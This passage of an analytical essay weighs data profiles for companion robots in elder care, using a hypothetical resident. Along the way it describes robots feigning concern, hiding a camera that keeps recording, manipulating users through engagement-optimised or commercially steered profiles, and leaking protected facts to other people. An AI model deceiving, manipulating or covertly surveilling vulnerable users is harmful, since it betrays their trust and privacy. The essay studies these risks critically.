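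If Edith's robot were offline and stored nothing, it could chat with her but would not remember her the next day. With an internet connection, it could also find a recording of any dance band she named, but it would still forget her. An offline robot with storage could remember both the band and her dizziness, but it could not alert Anna at home. A robot that stores data and goes online could do all of this. ElliQ and Hyodol are closest to this type, since both keep records of their users and can pass information to other people.

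Staying offline can also make the profile less accurate, as HARMONI's local language model showed, though that disadvantage may shrink as local models improve.

The grid is theoretical, and manufacturers or owners can move a robot from one type to another by changing its settings. It also treats storage as a yes-or-no decision, although a robot could keep Edith's list of songs and delete her conversations. Mannheim and colleagues themselves recommend letting users adjust what the robot collects and how it uses the data.

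The researchers name their small convenience sample as the study's main limitation. They found interviewees through their own networks, conferences, industry contacts and recommendations, so the study cannot show how common these views are among developers. They also did not interview older people, so the study includes only developers' accounts of what older people want.

### What older people ask for

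Irfan, Kuoppamäki and Skantze (2024), in *Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots with older adults through foundation models*, held four workshops in Stockholm with 28 people aged 66 to 86. The participants watched a researcher talk to a robot for two minutes, then discussed images and videos of everyday situations, such as a woman coming home from a family visit.

Participants wanted the robot to learn the names and ages of their relatives, ask after a brother in hospital, know their taste in films and remind them of doctor's appointments. Some wanted it to listen silently while they played cards with friends, so that they could talk about the evening with it afterwards. This would suit the user, but the robot would also hear the other players, who would be bystanders.

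They also wanted control over what the robot learned. One man wanted to be able to tell it "Forget it, delete it" after saying something he regretted. Others worried about hackers and surveillance, and one woman feared having to "censor yourself all the time".

Several participants wanted the robot to check who was talking to it. One man imagined somebody in a retirement home asking the robot what Karin had just told it. His example is a good argument for storing identifying data, because a robot must be able to tell people apart to keep one person's secrets from another. Irfan and colleagues recommend that companion robots recognise their users. Since face recognition works less well on older people, they suggest combining it with other information, such as age and gender. A robot may therefore need to store more about a user to keep their profile private from the neighbours.

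Irfan and colleagues are much less favourable to monitoring. They argue that relatives, carers and governments should not use companion robots for surveillance, because users would lose trust and tell the robot less. Anyone who wants one robot to be both a confidant and a health monitor has to answer this objection.

The workshop participants described what they wanted from an imagined robot. They did not talk to the robot themselves before or during the discussions. When they asked whether it could do what they suggested, the researchers said yes, so that current technology would not limit their ideas. The participants were healthy, and most lived with a partner. Some thought such a robot would be more useful to people in their nineties or people with dementia.

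Rahman and colleagues found a similar combination of wishes among their 11 participants and designed MeBo, a voice companion without a robot body, to satisfy both. MeBo labels each stored fact as stated by the user or inferred by the software, which would prevent the confusion an unlabelled profile can cause. Users can correct or delete entries and decide which relatives may see them. When 20 other older people tried MeBo, they still worried about what it kept and what would happen to their memories after they died.

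People with dementia are closer to Edith's situation. *Social robot design preferences as reported by stakeholders* (Green, Dao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 11 of them, along with 90 relatives and friends who care for someone with dementia, 11 paid carers and four healthcare providers. Most respondents lived in Australia. All four groups considered it acceptable for a robot to keep data for personalisation. In their comments, people with dementia and their families put more weight on safety and personalisation, while paid carers and providers put more weight on privacy and consent.

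Green and colleagues also measured how far the groups agreed on the importance of personalisation. They used a Bayes factor, which compares how likely the answers would be under two hypotheses:

$$BF_{10} = \frac{P(\text{answers} \mid \text{the groups differ})}{P(\text{answers} \mid \text{the groups agree})}$$

For personalisation the result was 0.012, meaning the answers were about 80 times more likely if the groups agreed than if they differed. This calculation left out the four providers because there were too few.

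Some respondents wanted data for purposes other than personalisation. One person with dementia wanted the robot to make sound and video recordings to detect elder abuse, and a family carer wanted spot checks on paid care staff. People who agree that robots may keep data may therefore have different ideas of what the data are for.

The survey is also weaker evidence about people with dementia than about their families, who outnumbered them eight to one. It took place online in 2023. Its participants with dementia lived in the community, not in care homes, and answered on a simplified scale that had no "borderline acceptable" option.

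### Whether remembering helps

People may want a robot to remember them but be no better off when it does. The case for detailed profiles therefore also depends on the stored data improving the user's care or wellbeing enough to justify keeping them. This is easy to accept for a list of medicines and appointments, but storing years of conversation needs evidence of benefit, and the early results are mixed. In Aschenbrenner and colleagues' study, 43 people, mostly students, watched videos of Kim and rated it as more sociable when it remembered personal details. *How to express social presence* reports no meaningful increase in a robot's social presence when it recalled earlier statements, but the conversations were only a short time apart. Malécot and colleagues leave the long-term effects of personalisation on trust and engagement to future research. If a short list typed in by Anna would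 help Edith as much as a record of everything she says, the list's usefulness would not justify keeping the record.

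## The case for collecting and keeping as little as possible

If Anna's short list would serve Edith as well as a record of everything she says, advocates of minimisation would rather the record did not exist, because safeguards can fail. A company can encrypt its customers' conversations and promise not to sell them, but a thief may get past the encryption and a new owner may drop the promise.

They also argue that most care tasks need very little data. To call Anna, the robot needs her phone number. To lead an exercise class, it needs a record of who should stay seated. Advocates therefore start from what the task requires, unlike the product manager whose robot saved everything it could record. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers sense only what a task needs,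 process it locally where they can, and turn it into simple events such as a missed medication prompt. The system should then share those events only with people the user has agreed to, and delete the underlying data on a fixed schedule.

Starting from the task is difficult because nobody knows in advance which remark will matter. Edith's dizziness, for example, becomes relevant to exercise only when she stands up. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also accept that strict privacy settings leave software with less to learn from, which may make it perform worse.

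### A robot that recorded nothing

A nursing home in Lleida, Spain, has tried a robot that held very little data. In *Systematic Hydration Rounds Versus a Socially Assistive Robot to Promote Fluid Intake*, Vallès-Carvajal, Selva-Pareja and colleagues (2026) followed 57 residents, whose average age was 85, for a month. On two of the home's four floors, a wheeled robot came round six times a day to encourage people to drink. It then went to the care workers, opened the form for that time of day on its touchscreen, and did not return to its charger until they had filled in the form. Twice a day it compared each resident's total with a target of 1,500 millilitres and offered congratulations or encouragement.

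The robot had a camera and a microphone but stored no sound or video. It kept only what the care workers typed in about each drink. It also showed a photograph of each resident, used with consent, so that the care workers could pick the right record. This was enough for the robot to give reminders, track progress and adapt its messages to each person.

The robot's reminders were not enough to make people drink more. Residents on the two floors where care workers gave the reminders drank about 354 millilitres a day more than those reminded by the robot, after adjustment for how much they drank beforehand and how much help they needed. This doesn't count against minimisation, because the study compared the robot with care workers and not with a robot that had a fuller profile.

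Residents who had trouble swallowing drank less, yet the robot measured everyone against the same 1,500 millilitres. A note about swallowing might have been a useful addition to their profiles. It would take one line, and the robot would not need to record anybody's conversations to obtain it.

### Asking instead of inferring

A robot can ask Edith how she feels instead of estimating it from her face. This avoids wrong guesses and keeps conclusions she doesn't know about out of her profile. But asking takes time and patience. If the robot doesn't keep her answer, it has to ask again the next day. On a bad day, her answer may also be less reliable than a note from Anna.

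In *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, Zhong and Schmiedel (2025) used interviews and group discussions to ask about a robot that would remind residents of a Swiss nursing home about therapy sessions and walk there with them. The 23 participants were five residents, eight caregivers, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders. They mentioned adapting to each resident's needs more often than they mentioned privacy. But Zhong and Schmiedel report that participants put privacy first when the two conflicted, because they feared data breaches and did not trust the robot to handle personal information well.

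That ranking may not reflect what the residents themselves wanted. They seemed willing to let the robot know about their hobbies and former jobs. The relatives objected most firmly, and all of them disliked giving it information about the family. One therapist would have given the robot no health information at all.

One of the bystanders cared more about who had told the robot things than about how much it knew. She did not want it to know where she lived before she had mentioned it, but said, "I am prepared to disclose what I tell." By that standard, Anna's typed-in list is a problem, even though it is the smallest profile anyone has proposed for Edith. A robot that learns Edith's tastes by talking to her has to listen to much more, and it will store much more unless it deletes the rest.

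For small talk, Zhong and Schmiedel suggest that the robot stick to current events, discuss personal topics only if the resident raises them, and change the subject if sensitive matters such as family come up. This would protect Anna's privacy, but it could irritate Edith, who may want to talk about Anna more than anything else.

### Sensing less than a camera sees

A robot can also use sensors that capture less detail. A depth sensor measures the distance to each point in the room, which gives the shapes of people and furniture without their colours and textures. LiDAR also measures distance, using laser light. Thermal cameras detect infrared radiation from warm bodies, and radar detects people from reflected radio waves. With skeletal sensing, software reduces a person to the positions of their joints, so the robot stores a moving stick figure instead of a video.

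These methods protect Edith from anyone who might later get hold of the data and see her undressed or distressed. Zhong and Schmiedel describe an earlier study in which medical staff and caregivers disagreed about a robot that would watch for falls in the bathroom. The medical staff worried about the older person's dignity, while the caregivers thought they needed to watch to do their job. The designers settled on software that analysed joint movements and did not store the camera's pictures.

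Showing people as stick figures protects their privacy only partly. Software often computes the figure from ordinary video, so the camera still captures everything for a moment. And in a lounge with eleven residents, a stoop or a walking frame may be enough to identify the person.

Each sensor also has drawbacks, as Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues explain. Depth cameras work poorly in some lighting and on reflective surfaces. LiDAR works in the dark, but it is more expensive, uses more power and cannot identify objects. None of these sensors can read the label on a packet of tablets. Some people also dislike constant 3D monitoring, so care homes often restrict it to places such as beds and doorways.

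A program can monitor sound only for events such as a shout, breaking glass or repeated coughing, and call for help without transcribing what anyone says. But a robot that holds conversations has to process speech, so this approach works better for a safety alarm than for a companion.

An older idea is to let the camera capture everything but have software censor the result. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Convolutional Neural Network-Based Embarrassing Situation Detection under Camera for Social Robot*, trained a home robot to recognise embarrassing situations and convert the images into less sensitive information before storing anything. It misclassified about 6% of test images. They also mention a simpler rule used for Hobbit, a care robot whose designers barred it from bathrooms and toilets. That rule doesn't depend on software recognising an embarrassing situation, but it means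 the robot cannot see someone fall there.

### Deleting recordings and setting expiry dates

A robot that needs ordinary pictures and sound can delete them as soon as it has used them. It might turn Edith's request for a song into text, play the song and delete the recording of her voice. Nobody can then replay the recording or run newer software on it to look for signs of dementia or depression. But if the robot misheard her, nobody can check the text against the original. The robot could reduce this risk by reading important entries back to her, or showing them to a care worker, before it deletes the recording.

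Retention limits apply the same idea to whatever the robot keeps. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *MemArena*, estimate from earlier research that a person typically speaks or hears at least 8,000 words of social conversation a day. At 8,000 words a day, a robot that heard and kept all of it would hold about 2.9 million words after a year. If it deleted each conversation after a week, a thief would find at most about 56,000.

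A single time limit for keeping all data would work badly. Edith's favourite songs are useful for as long as she lives in the home, while a request to turn the volume up is useless a minute later. Short limits also make it impossible to detect slow changes, such as Edith walking less steadily this winter than last. One compromise is to keep a weekly figure and delete the observations used to calculate it, though the figure would still be health data.

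According to Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues, studies show that older adults value fall detection and check-in calls but resist constant recording. They are more comfortable when a light shows that the microphone is on, when the system keeps data only briefly, and when they can review and delete what it has captured.

### Why a face embedding still identifies someone

Suppose the care home deletes every picture of Edith and keeps only her face embedding, the list of numbers the software stores to tell her apart from other people. The embedding still identifies her, even though it may look anonymous. Anyone with the database, the same face recognition model and a new photograph of Edith can find her entry and open her profile.

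An attacker can also reconstruct a face from the numbers in its embedding. In *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models*, Han, Li and Denzler (2026) trained a small program to translate embeddings from one recognition model into the form that an image generator accepts. The generator then produced five portraits from each embedding. The researchers tested whether four other recognition systems would match the portraits to the right person, with each system set to accept a wrong face about 1% of the time.

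The systems accepted an average of 84% and 77% of the portraits when the embeddings came from two ordinary recognition models. The averages ranged from 68% to 84% for four models designed to protect privacy. The test used celebrity photographs, which are probably clearer than most pictures a robot would take in a lounge.

This matters for HARMONI because the image generator normally takes embeddings from buffalo_l, HARMONI's face recognition model, so someone who stole its database could probably skip the translation. *CLIP-FTI* (Dai, Shen and colleagues, 2025) also rebuilt realistic faces from embeddings, with sharper eyes, noses and mouths than earlier methods. Even without rebuilding the face, software can estimate someone's sex and age from an embedding.

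Developers can encrypt embeddings so that the system can still compare them, but Han and colleagues note that this takes a lot of computing and makes recognition less accurate. Other methods scramble embeddings using less computing, but the researchers reconstructed faces from some scrambled embeddings too.

Edith can't change her face the way she could change a stolen password. The surest protection is therefore not to store the face embedding. The robot would then need another way to identify her, such as asking her name or having a care worker select it on the screen.

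### Keeping the processing on the robot

On-device processing means the robot, or a computer in the same building, does all the analysis. Edith's voice never reaches a company's servers, so the company's employees cannot listen to it and nobody can steal it from there. The robot also keeps working when the internet connection fails. But on-device processing doesn't by itself reduce what the robot stores, and it doesn't protect that data if someone steals the robot.

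The drawback of local processing that developers mention most often is lower accuracy, because the models that fit on local computers are smaller. In Malécot and colleagues' memory test, HARMONI's usual local model missed 24% of the facts, while GPT-4o in the cloud missed 2%. A smaller version of the local model, Gemma 3 12B, missed only 17%, although the entries it wrote were slightly less accurate.

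Those models are now old. In *OpenJarvis*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2026) tested newer ones on writing, research, coding and scheduling tasks. When they replaced the cloud model Claude Opus 4.6 with a small local model, Qwen3.5-9B, in two popular AI assistants, scores fell by 25 to 39 percentage points. Much of the drop came from the software around the model, which developers had designed for cloud models. After they adjusted the instructions, tools and memory settings to suit the local model, the gap shrank to between 6 and 17 points.

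The best local model, Qwen3.5-122B, averaged 80.3% across eight benchmarks, against 83.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. It is too large for a tabletop robot, but a care home could run it on a powerful computer in the building. Stronger cloud models have appeared since. None of the benchmark tasks involved an older person talking about their medication.

One method Saad-Falcon and colleagues used to improve local systems has a cloud model read records of the local system's failures and suggest changes. A care robot's records might contain residents' conversations. Developers could avoid sharing these with the cloud model by tuning the system on invented conversations before installing it.

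*DyadMem* (2026) is closer to what a companion robot has to do, since it tests whether models can build a memory of their user and answer questions from it. Sixteen open models answered an average of 47.7% of the questions correctly, and four proprietary ones answered 57.4%. The open models mainly had trouble collecting facts. They captured only 15% of what they should have stored, and only about half of the entries they stored were correct. They ran on a cluster of servers, so a robot's own computer might do worse.

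The same test offers some support for minimisation. When the researchers gave the models a correct set of memories instead of having them build their own, accuracy rose to between 79% and 96%. A short list that Anna or a care worker has checked is closer to that correct set than to a profile the robot compiled itself. The robot can't use the list to answer questions about things nobody wrote down, but it is more likely to answer correctly about the facts the list contains.

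Local models can also be slow. *Nexus* (2026) compared the same models on a phone and on a server. One of them, Qwen3.5-2B, answered 38 of 40 questions about simple pictures correctly on the phone and 37 on the server. But it took about 18 seconds to read a picture on the phone, and at most two seconds on the server. In *Offline-First Quantized AI* (2026), a maternal-health assistant on a phone with 6 gigabytes of memory took a median of 14.3 seconds to respond, over nine requests. After a silence that long, Edith might assume the robot hadn't heard her, or forget what she had asked. A robot could have a faster computer than a phone does, but it would cost more.

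A robot with no internet connection also can't provide current information. In a study by Malécot and colleagues, 20 people aged 65 to 91 tried HARMONI for 15 minutes each and rated its usability at 82.4 out of 100 on average, but some were frustrated that it couldn't tell them the weather or current transport fares. A robot could look up the forecast without sending any personal data except its approximate location, so developers can allow some internet access without uploading everything.

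Keeping data in the building does not stop the robot from revealing it to the wrong person. Zhang and Ma tested this with 50 simulated people over 15 simulated days. When they gave local models the right evidence, the models often revealed facts that they should have withheld from the person asking. With ordinary memory software, the models withheld protected facts only because they mostly failed to find them.

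Robots' memory is likely to improve. With one small model, better memory software raised accuracy on two kinds of question by about 22 and 21 percentage points, whereas switching to a model four times as large added at most 4.4. If George asks what the doctor told Edith, a robot with a better memory is more likely to know the answer. It is also more likely to tell him, unless its rules about whom to tell improve too. Advocates of minimisation would rather the robot never stored what the doctor said.

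### Giving the language model less to read

A robot that keeps a profile can still limit how much of it the language model receives. HARMONI, for example, retrieves only the relevant entries. When the model runs in the cloud, the company running it receives a line about Thursday's appointment instead of Edith's whole file. The model also receives fewer private facts that it might mention in the lounge.

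Malécot and colleagues compared this method with sending the whole profile, testing six language models and using another to judge the answers. On questions about specific subjects, all six gave better answers when they received only the relevant entries. In general conversation, the larger models also did better with only those entries, but the smaller ones tended to do better with the whole profile. A small local model may therefore sometimes need more of the profile than a large cloud model does.

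*Offline-First Quantized AI* also shows that extra material can make a model's answers worse. Adding passages from a local library to 74 of the maternal-health assistant's answers improved 11 but made four clearly worse, in some cases because the added text displaced the advice the woman needed. The passages contained medical information, not personal data, but irrelevant facts about a user could distract a model in the same way.

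When the software selects entries, it may leave out something important. If Edith asks for a second glass of sherry, a search for similar entries might find the one about her liking for sherry but miss the one about her tablets. Developers could mark a few safety facts that the model always receives. Selecting entries also does not reduce what the robot stores, so it does little to protect Edith if someone copies the database.

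### One reminder, built twice

Suppose Edith takes two tablets after breakfast and the care home wants the robot to remind her. An engineer could build the reminder using a full profile of Edith or only the data the reminder needs.

| Data held | Full profile | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Who she is | Name, face embedding, voiceprint, estimated age and gender | First name and room number |
| Medicine | Names, doses, reasons for taking them, side effects she has mentioned | "Two tablets after breakfast" |
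| Daily routine | When she wakes, eats and leaves the table, inferred from camera and microphone | None; a care worker taps the screen when she has finished eating |
| Conversation | Transcripts and summaries of everything she says | None; the robot deletes the sound once it has understood "yes", "no" or "later" |
| Mood and health | Daily estimates and changes over months | None |
| Result | Every response since she moved in | Taken or not taken, deleted after seven days |
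| Other people | George's remarks, Anna's visits and phone number | None |
| Where the data are | The robot and the company's servers | The robot |

Both versions can say, "Edith, it's time for your two tablets." The full version can do so without help from staff, just as she puts down her spoon. It might also detect that she refuses her tablets after bad nights, if it recognises her reliably and judges her sleep and mood correctly.

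The minimum version cannot confirm that it is talking to Edith. If she has swapped chairs with George, he might answer "yes" for her. The care worker who taps the screen has to check that the robot is speaking to the right person. Deleting the results after seven days loses little if the home keeps its own medication records, as it should with or without a robot.

A harder case is the morning when Edith answers, "They make me dizzy." The full version may add this to her profile, where it could help a doctor or sit unread for weeks. The minimum version has nowhere to store it. Its designers could have it ask, "Shall I tell a nurse?" and send a single message if she agrees. They could also let staff add a one-line note that is deleted after she has seen the doctor on Thursday. Either way, her complaint would reach someone who can act on it without the robot keeping a history of her health.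 But this only works if a nurse has time to read the message, and care homes are buying robots partly because they are short of staff.

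## The case that better data handling is not enough

Suppose the care home solves every data problem, so that nobody can steal Edith's profile, every entry in it is correct, and only people she has approved can read it. Some critics would still object, because they worry less about where her data end up than about how the robot treats her and how other people behave once she has it.

Sharkey and Sharkey's *Granny and the robots* (2012) is an early and influential statement of this view. Loss of privacy is only one of the six concerns it raises about robots in elder care. The others are less human contact, a feeling of being handled like an object, loss of liberty, deception and infantilisation, and how far confused or frail people should control robots. The paper judges robots by whether they improve older people's lives, not by whether they save carers work, and concludes that careful use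 could improve those lives.

Robots in 2012 could barely hold a conversation. The paper mentions a Japanese care home whose residents lost interest in a talking robot after about a month. A robot that remembers Edith may keep her interested for longer, which would make several of the concerns more serious.

### A robot that seems to care

On Friday the robot asks Edith whether she is still dizzy and tells her it has been worried. The robot has not been worried; a language model generated the sentence from an entry in her profile.

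Sparrow and Sparrow (2006), in *In the hands of machines?*, make the strongest case against this. They argue from three premises: robots cannot feel concern or affection; people who feel cared for by a robot do so because they believe, consciously or not, that it cares; and people want to be cared for, not just to believe that they are. They borrow a thought experiment from the philosopher Robert Nozick, in which a machine offers a convincing illusion of a better life. They say most people would not swap their real lives for it. If all three premises hold, the robot makes Edith feel better without making her better off. Its designers have also treated her as an object to manage, even if they meant to make her happy.

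Better security does not weaken these premises. A more accurate profile strengthens the illusion, because people show they care partly by remembering that someone was ill.

The second premise is the easiest to doubt. Edith may know that the robot is a machine and still enjoy talking to it. *Granny and the robots* calls this a "willing suspension of disbelief". It cites research in which children still saw two robots as possible friends after researchers had shown them how the machines worked. Coeckelbergh (2018), in *How to describe and evaluate “deception” phenomena*, compares such illusions to a magic show, where the audience helps to create the effect. Sparrow and Sparrow accept that people may enjoy a robot without being fooled, but they compare the pleasure to having an interesting view from a window. They doubt that it would improve anyone's wellbeing much or for long, which researchers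 could test.

In *Robot Betrayal*, Danaher argues that a robot showing feelings it doesn't have is usually not a worrying form of deception. He thinks we should judge a robot by how it behaves, not by what may be happening inside it. He is much more concerned about robots that hide what they can do, which he calls betrayal. He discusses a robot whose eyes look away from the user while a hidden camera keeps recording. This would wrong Edith however securely the robot stored the video, and nobody could defend it as a fiction she enjoys, because she wouldn't know about it.

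The comparison with a magic show also assumes an audience that knows it is watching a trick. Sharkey and Sharkey (2021) point out in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!* that this is less likely when the audience has cognitive impairments. They describe baby dolls that carers give to people with dementia. The manufacturers designed some of these dolls as children's toys and did not intend to deceive anyone, yet some people try to feed them or give up their own beds for them.

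Sharkey and Sharkey conclude that deception doesn't require intent, and that it is wrong when it causes harm. Edith might be harmed, for example, if she told a robot friend things she wants kept private or followed advice that doesn't suit her. By this standard, a comforting false belief that harmed nobody could be acceptable. So the objection to feigned concern, unlike the objection to concealed recording, depends on evidence of harm.

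### How people feel about being fooled

*Companion robots to mitigate loneliness among older adults* (Berridge, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) reports a June 2020 survey of an online panel of American adults. The analysis covered 825 people aged 25 to 88, with an average age of 64. The survey briefly described robots that can hold conversations and showed pictures of two, including ElliQ.

People were asked to imagine that they had dementia and to say how comfortable they would be if their main carer let them believe that an artificial companion was human. They were also asked whether a talking companion would make them feel less lonely if they were lonely.

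| Answer | Under 65 | 65 and over | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somewhat or very uncomfortable with the deception | 64% | 73% | 69% |
| Companion would probably or definitely not make them less lonely | 58% | 76% | 69% |

Older respondents were more sceptical on both questions, although these robots are meant for them. After adjustment for other differences, women were less comfortable with the deception than men, and people confident with computers were more comfortable with it.

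The survey shows what people expected, not how they reacted to a robot. About a quarter reported memory problems, but the researchers did not set out to survey people living with dementia. Several respondents wrote that they could not predict how they would feel if they had dementia, and 16 thought they would no longer care. The panel was also about 95% white and better educated than the American population.

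The question about dementia also described an extreme case. Edith could know that the robot isn't human and still believe that it is fond of her. The survey is good evidence that many people dislike the thought of someone letting them mistake a machine for a person, but weaker evidence of what they think about a robot that claims to have been worried.

### Being watched at home

Of the 825 respondents, 315 wrote comments, and privacy was the most common theme, raised by 45 people. Many of them worried about data security or what companies would do with the data, and better safeguards could address those concerns. But Berridge and colleagues also report a feeling that robots that collect sound amount to too much monitoring.

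That complaint rests on the ideas that people behave differently when they think they are being watched, and that home is one of the few places where they shouldn't have to. If a robot is always listening, Edith loses some of that freedom even if nobody ever plays back a recording. *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions* (2025) goes further, arguing that a robot's presence alone can influence behaviour, even when it isn't monitoring anything. The woman in Stockholm who feared having to censor herself might still do so in front of a robot that had stored nothing, unless she was sure of that.

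*Granny and the robots* points out that someone with Alzheimer's disease may forget that a robot is monitoring her and act as if she were alone. Security offers her little protection, because the person watching may have permission. An operator could, for example, steer the robot into her room before she is dressed. The paper suggests that the robot should first do the equivalent of knocking and wait for her to invite it in.

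Monitoring can also turn into control. A robot that recognises danger could turn off the cooker, then stop someone from climbing on a chair, and eventually take away their fattening food. Each step might make the person safer, and could happen without a data breach. *Granny and the robots* warns of a "slippery slope towards authoritarian robotics".

Still, the alternative to a robot may be worse. Someone who often falls may have to choose between electronic monitoring and moving into a care home, where she could have less privacy. Even Sparrow and Sparrow accept that monitoring by machine may be better when frequent visits from carers would be intrusive. Older people and their families may disagree about this. Jenkins and Draper's *Care Monitoring and Companionship* (2015) discusses the tensions that can arise between older people, relatives and paid carers when a care robot in the home is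 also used for monitoring.

*Granny and the robots* describes a home that engineers fitted out for one man with dementia, without using a robot. The system turned off the taps and cooker if he left them on for some time, but he could override it. When he got up at night, the toilet light came on and a voice prompted him to go. If he went near the front door, he heard a recording of his daughter encouraging him to go back to bed, and the system alerted staff only if he left. He slept better and had fewer problems with continence. This was a single case, and it took detailed observation and long discussions with his daughter and care workers. But it shows that a system can monitor someone without taking control away from him.

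The surveillance argument is strong against a robot that listens all day, but much weaker against one that only listens for a "yes" after breakfast. Researchers would have to measure how much people change their behaviour around either robot.

### Steering someone the robot knows well

Suppose Edith's profile records that she feels low on Sunday evenings, after Anna goes home. The robot could use this to suggest phoning Anna. It could also use it to keep Edith talking, or to recommend a more expensive subscription when she is least likely to refuse.

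The profile shows what moves Edith and when, and she trusts the robot. Whoever sets the robot's goals may want something different from what she wants. This is plausible because ElliQ's maker has already changed its sales pitch to appeal to health insurers. Encryption would not protect Edith here, because the company already has access to its own system.

*Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026) defines manipulation as exploiting how people think or feel, mainly to serve the system's or designer's aims rather than what the user would want on reflection. Its framework follows five risks from a robot's design to its retirement: manipulation, loss of autonomy, biased profiles, dehumanisation and privacy violations. The framework draws on three expert workshops and existing research, with no new experiment, so it can explain how a risk might develop but not how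 often it does.

Andriella and colleagues argue that having a body can make a robot more persuasive than a voice or a screen. The robot shares a room with its user, turns towards her and moves, and people tend to see intention and care in such behaviour. The paper cites mixed evidence. A review of 65 studies found that people viewed physical robots more favourably than virtual ones, and in healthcare people trusted robots more than tablets and were more willing to follow the robots' instructions. But other studies found no significant difference in trust between a robot and an on-screen version of it, or between a robot and a smart speaker.

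The risk grows with long use because the robot collects more information about its user, and she may become less careful about what she tells it. If the software is designed to maximise engagement, it will also learn which remarks keep her talking, and her replies will seem to confirm that those remarks work. This can happen without anyone intending it, and the company may even count it as a success. Andriella and colleagues mention a care-home resident who refused to sleep without Paro, so people can become very attached even to a robot that holds almost no information about them.

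Influence isn't always manipulation, though. A good care worker uses what she knows about Edith to persuade her to drink more. Andriella and colleagues accept influence that serves the user's own goals, is done openly, and leaves her free to refuse. They object to using a profile for somebody else's benefit, which doesn't rule out profiles altogether.

Personalised robots could in principle manipulate older users, and better security does not remove that danger. The framework cannot show whether companies are steering older users this way. Andriella and colleagues say that researchers still know little about the long-term effects of manipulation or how people react when they notice it.

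### Treating Edith as a type

When a robot first meets Edith, it may estimate her age from her face. If it then speaks more slowly and offers easier quizzes, it is treating her according to assumptions about people in their eighties. If she only gets easy questions, her answers will seem to confirm that she needs them.

Andriella and colleagues warn that software may not detect this problem, because its predictions keep coming true. Over months, a robot that underestimates someone could also hold back her rehabilitation or learning. This can happen even when the original guess is right. Edith really is 84, but her age alone is a very poor guide to how difficult her quizzes should be.

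People stereotype one another too, and a detailed profile could be a remedy. Once the robot has recorded that Edith finishes the hard crossword every morning, it has no reason to rely on her age. It could also occasionally offer her something harder than her profile suggests. Better data handling therefore answers much of this objection, although it may require the robot to collect more data about her.

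Dehumanisation is harder to fix. Andriella and colleagues argue that software can reduce a person to a set of preferences and habits to optimise, even if every entry is accurate. Correcting Edith's profile would not prevent that. But they acknowledge that the case for this risk is more conceptual than empirical, with little direct evidence from people's interactions with robots.

Infantilisation is easier to observe. Hyodol looks like a small grandchild and Robin acts like a little girl, and some people may find it demeaning to be given one. *Granny and the robots* cites critics of doll therapy who object that it treats dementia as a second childhood. It also cites research in which older people regarded robots as a respectable, grown-up interest. Reactions probably differ, so a care home would have to ask its residents.

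### Cheap company and fewer visits

Anna may feel less guilty about missing a Sunday if she knows that the robot chats with her mother every afternoon and remembers what they talked about. *Granny and the robots* gives the hypothetical example of a family saying, "Don't worry about Granny, she's got the robot to talk to". This excuse becomes more convincing as the robot gets to know Edith better.

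One premise of the argument is that older people need human contact, which few would dispute. *Granny and the robots* cites, among other research, a five-year study of 823 older people in Chicago in which lonelier people were more likely to develop Alzheimer's disease. This doesn't prove that loneliness caused the disease, but the case for human contact hardly depends on that.

The argument also assumes that much of older people's human contact comes with practical help. For an isolated person, the cleaner may be the main visitor of the week. Sparrow and Sparrow therefore object even to robots that only clean floors. They add that having another person take your wishes seriously, even about where to put a chair, is part of feeling in control of your life.

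The last premise is about money. Sparrow and Sparrow report that staff accounted for 75 to 80% of operating costs in Australian high-care homes. They expect managers to use robots to replace staff, whatever the designers intended. Thirty-two of the people who commented in Berridge and colleagues' survey also worried about losing human contact or replacing it with machines. One feared that robots would become the easier and cheaper option for the care system and leave older people more isolated.

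But a robot takes no company away from someone who would otherwise speak to nobody all day. Sparrow and Sparrow object that "a robot or nothing" is often a false choice, because the same money might pay for some human care. Studies of robots can make the same mistake. *Granny and the robots* points out that a robot may look beneficial only because the people without one received no extra attention.

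Robots can also bring people together. In one study that the paper cites, care-home residents talked to each other more when Paro was there. In another, an 84-year-old man talked much more with his children once they had a robot dog to talk about.

It is therefore still unclear whether robots reduce human contact overall. In the German homes that tested Navel, staff had to accompany its sessions, so it could hardly have replaced many people. That could change as robots become more independent. To find out, researchers would need to count visits and staff hours before and after robots arrive, and compare the changes with those in similar homes without robots.

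*Granny and the robots* suggests that a companion robot could track how much human contact its user has and alert carers when she has too little. But the robot would have to log Anna's visits, so protecting Edith from neglect would mean watching her family more closely.

### Refusing a robot on someone's behalf

Even someone who accepts these arguments has a reason not to ban companion robots from care homes altogether. If Edith understands what the robot is and wants it, overruling her would also be disrespectful. A ban would also apply to the 24% of people aged 65 and over in Berridge and colleagues' survey who thought a talking companion would probably or definitely make them feel less lonely.

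Sparrow and Sparrow agree that older people's views should decide the matter. They propose a deliberative poll, in which a representative group would study the question at length, question both roboticists and their critics, and then vote on options that include more human care. Sparrow and Sparrow thought it highly unlikely that older people would endorse most of the uses roboticists had proposed. But they made that prediction in 2006, about robots that could do far less than today's. The later survey doesn't settle the question either, because its respondents answered after reading a few sentences and had no chance to discuss the alternatives.

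*Granny and the robots* favours rules over a ban, such as a limit on how long carers may leave someone with only a robot for company. This limit would protect Edith's contact with people regardless of what the robot stores about her. It would also apply when a resident would rather spend the afternoon with the robot than in the lounge.

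## Whether profiles improve engagement, trust and wellbeing

Supporters of detailed profiles assume that older people will be better off with a robot that remembers them than with one that doesn't. To test this, researchers would have to give the same robot to two similar groups, with profiles for only one group, and compare their engagement, trust and wellbeing. Most studies with older people have instead asked whether they like a robot that already remembers them, or compared people who have a robot with people who have none.

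### Five minutes with TIAGo

The study closest to a direct test took place at an Italian university in May 2024. For *Personalization and Generative Dialogue in Social Robotics for Eldercare*, Pozzi, Nasato and colleagues (2026) invited 18 older people (average age 76) and 18 people under 30 to talk to TIAGo, a wheeled robot with an arm and a movable head. Each person had three conversations in random order, lasting about five minutes each.

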